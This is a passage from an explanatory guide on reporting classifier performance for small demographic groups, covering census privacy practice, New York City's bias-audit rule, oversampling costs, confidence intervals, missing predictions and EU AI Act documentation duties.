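In Canada's 2021 census, 0.14% of people aged 15 and over were non-binary and 0.19% were transgender. Girard and Ménard (2025), in *A Safe and Inclusive Approach to Disseminating Statistical Information*, explain how the national statistics agency handles such small groups when it publishes gender figures for small areas. It uses two categories, "Men+" and "Women+", and assigns each non-binary person to one of them at random. The probabilities can match the local ratio of men to women. In their example, three non-binary people in one region each have a 34.8% chance of being assigned to "Men+". Basing the assignment on sex at birth would make statistical sense,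 but the agency considers it more respectful and prudent not to.

Everyone then counts in the totals, and nobody can work out how many non-binary people live in a small area. The agency recommends that most surveys report three categories only in national figures, if at all. It still wants surveys to offer the non-binary option, because this is more respectful and helps reduce non-response.

Random assignment would be a poor choice for a per-group performance table. It protects people, but it removes the non-binary score just as deleting the row would, and a reader may not notice that the score is missing.

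Some critics find the agency's approach too restrictive, and others want even more restraint. Statistics Canada reports that a lack of detailed data on transgender and non-binary people was one of the gaps people mentioned most often in consultations on the 2026 census. Girard and Ménard think the rules may loosen over time, as they did for same-sex couples.

#### New York City's 2% rule

New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. The audit compares selection rates, not precision or recall. For each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and for their combinations, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the category's selection rate divided by that of the category with the highest rate.

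Under § 5-301 *Bias Audit* in the Rules of the City of New York, the auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. But the published summary must still give the number of applicants in that category, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for the exclusion. This was the text of the rule in November 2025. The city added the exclusion after public comments on a draft, according to the DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). (The DCWP is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.)

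A percentage is an odd test of whether a selection rate is reliable, because reliability depends mainly on how many people are in the category. With a million applicants, an auditor could leave out a category of 19,000 people, even though its selection rate would be accurate to within one percentage point. With few applicants, tiny categories stay in. One of the rule's examples has 168 applicants and includes a category of four people, or 2.4% of the total. Three of the four have high scores, and the resulting rate of 75% ties for the highest in the table, so the other categories are compared against it. If the fourth person had also scored high, the impact ratio of every other category would have fallen by a quarter.

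The rule's examples have only two sex categories, male and female. They report applicants whose sex or race is unknown as a single count, with no selection rate. If an employer records non-binary applicants as "unknown", the audit won't show how the tool treats them.

The strongest reason to leave out a small group is that publishing its results could identify someone. Noise is a weaker reason, because an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 shows readers that nobody knows how well the model works for that group. If the row is missing, readers may assume the group has no problems, and the developer is under less pressure to collect more data. Some groups will never reach 2% of any representative sample, so a 2% cutoff would always exclude them. The city's approach, which drops the ratio but still publishes the count and the rate, avoids part of this problem but does nothing for privacy.

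### Collecting more data

Only collecting more data provides new information about the group. Enlarging a random sample is inefficient, because only about one recruit in 70 would be non-binary at the rate in Fadaei and colleagues' survey. Oversampling means recruiting enough people from a small group that it makes up a larger share of the sample than of the population.

If an evaluator oversamples a small group, the overall score needs a correction but the group's own score does not. Suppose non-binary people are 1% of the population and the evaluator makes them 5% of a sample of 10,000. In the overall score, each non-binary person gets a weight of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 and everyone else gets 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. The weights add about as much uncertainty to the overall score as losing 3% of the sample would, while the non-binary group grows from 100 people to 500.

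Weighting small groups can also make estimates more variable. *Including Non-binary Gender in the Calibration Strategy* reports that this risk led Statistics Canada not to use non-binary counts when adjusting the weights of the 2021 long-form census. Weights also can't correct for biased recruitment. If all the new non-binary annotators come from one activist group, their labels may be a poor guide to how other non-binary people would label the data.

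#### More people, not more labels

If labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, as assumed in the section on sampling error, 280 labels from 14 people give about as much information as 42 independent labels, while 280 labels from 60 people give about as much as 133. One person's labels can never give more information than 1/0.3 = 3.3 independent labels, however many texts that person reads.

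But finding another person costs more than asking for another label. The earlier goal of an 80% chance of detecting a recall of 0.65 for non-binary annotators, when it is 0.75 for everyone else, requires about 363 independent hate speech labels. As an illustration, suppose a one-question screening survey costs $0.15 per person, so finding a non-binary participant costs $10.50. Each participant then gets $1 for reading the instructions and $0.20 per label.

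| Texts per person | Non-binary participants | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | 800 | $2,000 |
| 10 | 135 | 1,350 | $1,820 |
| 20 | 122 | 2,440 | $1,890 |
| 40 | 116 | 4,640 | $2,260 |

Having each person label about ten texts costs the least. Going from 20 to 40 texts per person nearly doubles the number of labels but reduces the number of participants needed by only six. Without screening, the evaluator would need about 9,450 people labeling ten texts each to reach 135 non-binary participants, which would cost about $28,000. If the platform already records who is non-binary, there is no screening cost, and five texts per person would cost only $320 in total.

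#### Shared texts and a fair comparison

The new labels also need to be comparable with those from other groups. In the hate speech data, each text has about four labels on average, and at most 64 of the 2,670 test texts have one from a non-binary annotator, so a difference between groups can reflect which texts each group happened to label. Nearly all of the hate speech test annotators were also in the training data for Zhang and Çöltekin's models. If the new non-binary annotators were not, a model could do worse on them because it wasn't trained on their labels.

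The evaluator can avoid both problems by also recruiting new women and men and giving everyone texts from the same pool. Recruiting a thousand of them, with ten texts each, would cost $3,000. Because their recall is also an estimate, the non-binary group has to grow by about 15%, to 154 people. The whole plan then costs about $5,100. The screening survey would have to reach nearly 10,800 people, about as many as labeled the hate speech corpus, so the number of people on the platform may limit the plan more than the budget does.

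The pool of texts shouldn't be too small, because if everybody labeled the same ten, the comparison would be fair but would hold only for those ten. With 200 texts, each would get about eight labels from non-binary annotators and 50 from women and men. The evaluator could include more texts about non-binary people than a random sample would contain, report them separately, and give them less weight in the overall score. This would test whether the model does worst where the group's views differ most from other people's. It would also mean asking non-binary people to read hateful comments about their own group, which is another reason to recruit more people and give each fewer texts.

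#### Pooling across studies

A single study may never find 154 non-binary annotators, but ten studies with 15 each would together have nearly that many. Pooling works best if each study first computes the gap between its non-binary participants and everyone else, since one study may have harder texts or a higher base rate than another. The pooled estimate is then the average of these gaps, with more weight on the more precise ones. If five studies each estimate the gap with a standard error of 0.10, the pooled estimate has a standard error of 0.045.

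Studies can be combined only if they measure the same thing and define the group in the same way. The two datasets in the running example fail the first condition because one covers hate speech and the other toxicity. A study that merged its non-binary participants into "other" fails the second, even if its researchers originally recorded them separately. Model-based pooling, described earlier, can make better use of existing data, but it can't replace these missing participants.

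## What a per-group report should contain

Zhang and Çöltekin's tables give only a test size and five F1 scores for each group. Calculating those scores already produced most of the missing numbers, so publishing them would have taken almost no extra work.

| What to report for each group | The misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Number of people and number of cases | Treating 250 labels from about 40 people as 250 independent observations |
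| Actual positives and predicted positives | Trusting the recall of a group of 100 that has only five positives |
| True positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives | Assuming that the measures left out would look like the published one |
| Precision and recall next to F1 | Assuming that two groups with the same F1 suffer the same kind of mistake |
| The F1 of always predicting "positive" | Admiring an F1 of 0.90 that the model could get by flagging everyone |
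| A 95% interval, how the evaluator computed it and what it covers | Taking a small gap for a real one, or a "±" over training runs for the whole uncertainty |
| The model's threshold and the cutoff that defines a positive | Blaming the model for a difference that comes from a cutoff |
| Cases with no prediction or no recorded group | Thinking that the score covers everybody |
| Number of training runs and the group's spread across them | Taking one lucky run for a property of the method |
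| Which groups and measures the evaluator chose before seeing results | Mistaking a pattern that turned up in a search for a confirmed hypothesis |
| Every comparison made, including those that showed nothing | Being impressed by the worst of 75 groups |

The four confusion counts are the most useful entry, because precision, recall, F1 and the numbers of positives can be calculated from them. The report also needs a column for the number of people, which can't be calculated from these counts. If a developer trained the model several times, each run has its own counts. The main table can show the counts for the model that people will use, and a separate file can hold the others.

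Missing group labels are easy to overlook. The hate speech test set has 10,359 labels, but the three gender rows add up to 10,307. The other 52 appear in no gender row, and they are nearly as numerous as the labels from non-binary annotators.

It can also help to report the miss rate, the share of positives that the model misses, instead of recall. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that readers barely notice differences between numbers close to 100%. In their example, a system misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The gap between recalls of 0.99 and 0.90 looks modest, but the system is ten times as likely to miss a non-binary person. Ratios like this need the counts next to them, because in a group with 40 positives, going from one miss to two doubles the rate.

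### Two rows rewritten

Here are two rows of the running example in this form. The last column shows which figures are published and which are invented for illustration. The ranges in parentheses are 95% Wilson intervals, widened to account for several labels per person using the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier.

| | Non-binary, hate speech | Doctoral degree, toxicity | Figures |
|---|---|---|---|
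| Annotators | 14 | 41 | Invented |
| Labels | 64 | 250 | Published |
| Labels without a prediction | 0 | 0 | Invented |
| Positive according to annotators | 27 | 110 | Invented |
| Positive according to the model | 29 | 111 | Invented |
| TP, FP, FN, TN | 20, 9, 7, 28 | 58, 53, 52, 87 | Invented |
| Precision | 0.69 (0.43 to 0.87) | 0.52 (0.38 to 0.66) | Invented |
| Recall | 0.74 (0.47 to 0.90) | 0.53 (0.38 to 0.67) | Invented |
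| F1 from these counts | 0.71 (0.50 to 0.86) | 0.52 (0.40 to 0.65) | Invented |
| F1 of always predicting "positive" | 0.59 | 0.61 | Invented |
| Mean F1 over six runs | 0.711 | 0.525 | Published |
| Standard deviation of F1 across runs | 0.05 | 0.03 | Invented |
| F1 for all annotators | 0.725 | 0.645 | Published |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | Published |
| Ratings that count as positive | Any above zero | Any above zero | Published |
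| Groups in the same table | 33 | 42 | Published |

If these counts were real, the first row would justify this sentence: "On 64 labels from 14 non-binary annotators, F1 was 0.71 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.86), which is too imprecise to show whether the model predicts their judgments better or worse than other people's." It would not justify saying that the model works equally well for them.

The second row would justify a somewhat stronger statement: "On 250 labels from 41 annotators with doctorates, F1 was 0.52 (0.40 to 0.65), below the 0.61 that the model would get by calling every comment toxic. This was the lowest F1 among 42 groups, so it needs a test on new annotators before anyone concludes that the model does worse for people with doctorates."

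Both sentences are longer than "F1 = 0.711" and "F1 = 0.525", but a journalist or a manager could quote either without misleading anyone.

### Cases without a prediction

Some classifiers give no answer when their confidence is low, and language models refuse some requests. If the evaluator leaves these cases out, a model can score higher by answering only the easy ones.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) measures how much this matters for tools that guess a person's race or gender from their name. These tools are not group-aware models, because they predict demographics instead of taking them as input, but missing predictions cause the same problem in both. One test used 17,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their race as white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 received each voter's name and country and gave a usable answer for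 about half of them.

It labeled only 1,250 of the 5,000 Black voters, 840 of them correctly. These are its results for the category "Black", with counts worked out from the published percentages, so they may be off by a few voters:

| | Unlabeled voters left out | Unlabeled voters count as missed |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 840 | 840 |
| False positives | 37 | 37 |
| False negatives | 410 | 4,160 |
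| Precision | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| F1 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

An F1 of 0.79 is the highest of the ten tools compared, and 0.29 is the third lowest. Precision is the same in both columns because it depends only on the voters the model labeled Black.

The report needs the number of missing predictions for each group, because overall coverage does not show differences between groups. Haiku labeled about 50% of voters overall, but 82% of Hispanic voters, 71% of Asian voters, 33% of white voters and 25% of Black voters.

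The cases Haiku left unlabeled were also harder than the rest. Pyethnicity, a traditional tool that labels everyone, correctly classified 77% of the Black voters Haiku labeled and 60% of those it didn't. Haiku's apparent lead over pyethnicity came from labeling only some voters. When Pipal and colleagues kept only the half of all voters for whom pyethnicity's confidence was highest, pyethnicity was right 94% of the time, compared with 89% for Haiku on the voters it labeled.

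A report is more useful if it lists each kind of missing answer separately. Haiku refused for 21% of voters and answered "Unknown" for 29%. Among Black voters, the "Unknown" answers were mostly for older people and the refusals mostly for younger ones. The wording of the request also mattered, and one version led to refusals for 99% of names. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

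How to count a missing prediction depends on how the predictions are used. If a hospital gives extra care only to patients whom the model flags, a patient without a prediction gets none, so the evaluator should count them as not flagged. If a nurse reviews every patient without a prediction, it would be unfair to count them as missed, but the table should show how many the nurse has to review. When the use isn't known, the safest option is to report the results both ways.

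Cases can also go missing before the classifier runs. Barocas and colleagues give the example of face identification, which works only after another program has detected a face in the picture. A test that uses only pictures with detected faces leaves out the people whose faces the detection program missed.

A table with rows only for the categories the model can return would leave out people who belong to any other category. Pipal and colleagues sampled 2,000 more voters who were American Indian, multiracial or of another race, and every label these voters received was wrong because the tools offer only four categories. They also cite a survey of scholars in which every gender tool misclassified all 139 non-binary respondents.

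### A table with intervals for every group

Choi and colleagues, whose language model imitates survey respondents, report the number of people and a 95% bootstrap interval for every subgroup. Their layout would suit any measure, including precision and recall, which they don't use. In the selection of their rows below, "agreement" is the score from the section on sampling error, with 1 as a perfect match, and "average error" is how far the simulation is from each person's real score for telling true claims from false ones.

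| Group | People | Agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,392 | 0.85 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.64) |
| Men | 719 | 0.89 (0.79 to 0.93) | 0.62 (0.59 to 0.66) |
| Women | 673 | 0.77 (0.62 to 0.85) | 0.60 (0.57 to 0.63) |
| Aged 55 to 69 | 434 | 0.69 (0.51 to 0.80) | 0.61 (0.57 to 0.66) |
| Conservatives | 215 | 0.40 (0.00 to 0.65) | 0.61 (0.55 to 0.68) |
| Liberals | 365 | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.85) | 0.65 (0.60 to 0.71) |

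The intervals keep readers from concluding too much or too little from the score of 0.40 for conservatives. The data are also consistent with a score of 0.65, so the simulation may have captured more than half of the pattern for this group. But even 0.65 is well below the overall score, so the group's small size isn't a reason to dismiss the result as noise.

Choi and colleagues also disclose that their agreement score normally covers twelve traits but covers eleven in the rows that split people by politics, because they had to drop political orientation there. Without this note, readers would assume that all the rows measure the same thing.

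The table could still be improved by adjusting for the number of subgroup results, which it doesn't do even though it reports 32 of them (four measures for each of eight subgroups).

### What existing formats require

Four widely known resources cover per-group results. In 2019, researchers led by Margaret Mitchell at Google proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. Fairlearn is a free Python library that computes any chosen measure for each group. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models. The EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what that documentation must contain.

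| Format | Results by group | Group sizes | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Yes, including combinations of attributes | Not explicitly | When possible |
| Fairlearn | Yes | If the user adds a count | If the user turns on the bootstrap |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes, for key subgroups | People and outcomes in each analysis | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Yes, for accuracy | No | No |

Of the four, only TRIPOD+AI clearly calls for confidence intervals for subgroups, but it is a guideline, so its effect depends on whether journals and reviewers enforce it. Model cards also have fields for the decision threshold and for how the developer estimated uncertainty, but they are voluntary, and a developer can fill in the group section with scores that have no intervals.

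Fairlearn's bootstrap resamples rows of data. In data like Zhang and Çöltekin's, one annotator has several rows, so the user would have to write code that resamples annotators instead.

None of the four explicitly calls for reporting how many predictions the model declined to make in each group, or for listing every comparison the evaluator tried.

#### The EU AI Act

Annex IV requires developers to document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom they intend the system to be used. They must also describe the test data and the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. Signed reports of every test could make it harder for developers to omit an unfavorable comparison.

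But Annex IV mentions neither confidence intervals nor the number of people in each group. A developer could apparently report 100% accuracy for non-binary applicants without disclosing that it tested only three. A description of the test data's "main characteristics" might include group sizes, though this isn't explicit.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. This amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most systems already on the market before those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

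The amendment left the list in Annex IV as the minimum, but small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies may provide the information on a simplified form that the Commission must create. It is not yet clear how much detail about groups this form will contain. Technical standards could require intervals, but their preparation has been delayed, which the European Union gives as one reason for the postponement.

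The documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify systems, so the public may never see it. A job applicant who wants to know how well a hiring tool works for people like them would still depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

The amendment also makes it easier to collect the data. A new article lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive information, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must delete the information once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A developer who has kept only an F1 score at that point can't compute anything else, which is another reason to record the four counts for each group. (In very small groups even the counts may reveal something about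 individuals.)

### Objections

A table covering every group and model can be too long to read. Zhang and Çöltekin have about 75 groups and five models, which would mean about 375 sets of counts and intervals. The main table can cover only the one or two models that matter, giving each group's number of people, number of positives, and precision, recall and F1 with an interval. The rest can go into a downloadable file. Choi and colleagues do something similar, putting most intervals in an appendix.

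A more serious concern is that intervals can give a false sense of precision. The range of 0.50 to 0.86 for non-binary annotators depends on an assumed correlation and doesn't account for variation from retraining or for biased recruitment. Reporting 0.711 without an interval is worse, because it gives three decimal places when one more correct prediction would change the second. A developer can reduce the problem by rounding to two decimals and listing what the interval leaves out.

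An interval from 0.50 to 0.86 is as compatible with a serious problem as with excellent performance, but a company could also use such wide intervals as an excuse, calling every small group's result "inconclusive" and deciding that there is nothing to fix. One remedy is to decide before the test what will happen if a result is inconclusive. For a medical tool, for example, the hospital could commit to having a doctor check every prediction for that group until more data are available. Because the checks cost money, the company would then have a reason to collect those data.

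The remaining objection is that a developer can comply with every item and still choose the most flattering measure. In Choi and colleagues' table, the simulation looks much worse for conservatives on agreement, but its average error for them is 0.61, the same as for everyone. A company that published only the average error could truthfully report no gap.

Publishing the four counts lets readers compute whichever measure they care about, which may differ from one reader to another. Barocas and colleagues describe a face identification system that controls access to a workplace. A false positive lets in an outsider, which mostly harms the employer, while a false negative locks out an employee. An employer could easily report only the false positives. Naming the main measure before the test, with a reason, makes it harder to switch to a better-looking one afterwards.

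#### Do readers understand intervals?

There seems to be little direct evidence on how people read intervals in fairness reports, but psychology researchers misread a confidence interval in a 2014 study by Hoekstra and colleagues. On average, the 120 participants accepted more than three of six false statements about it.

For the few comparisons that matter most, the report should give an interval for the difference between groups, because readers of a per-group table are likely to mistake overlapping intervals for evidence that the groups don't differ. On hate speech, if all labels are independent, the interval for F1 is about 0.72 to 0.75 for women and about 0.69 to 0.73 for men. These intervals overlap slightly, yet the difference of 0.024 is statistically significant, because two independent errors are rarely both extreme in the directions that would close the gap.

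A plain sentence next to each important row, like the two for non-binary annotators and doctorate holders, may help readers more than the interval alone. The evaluator can use it to state what they think the numbers support, and readers who disagree can check that conclusion against the counts.
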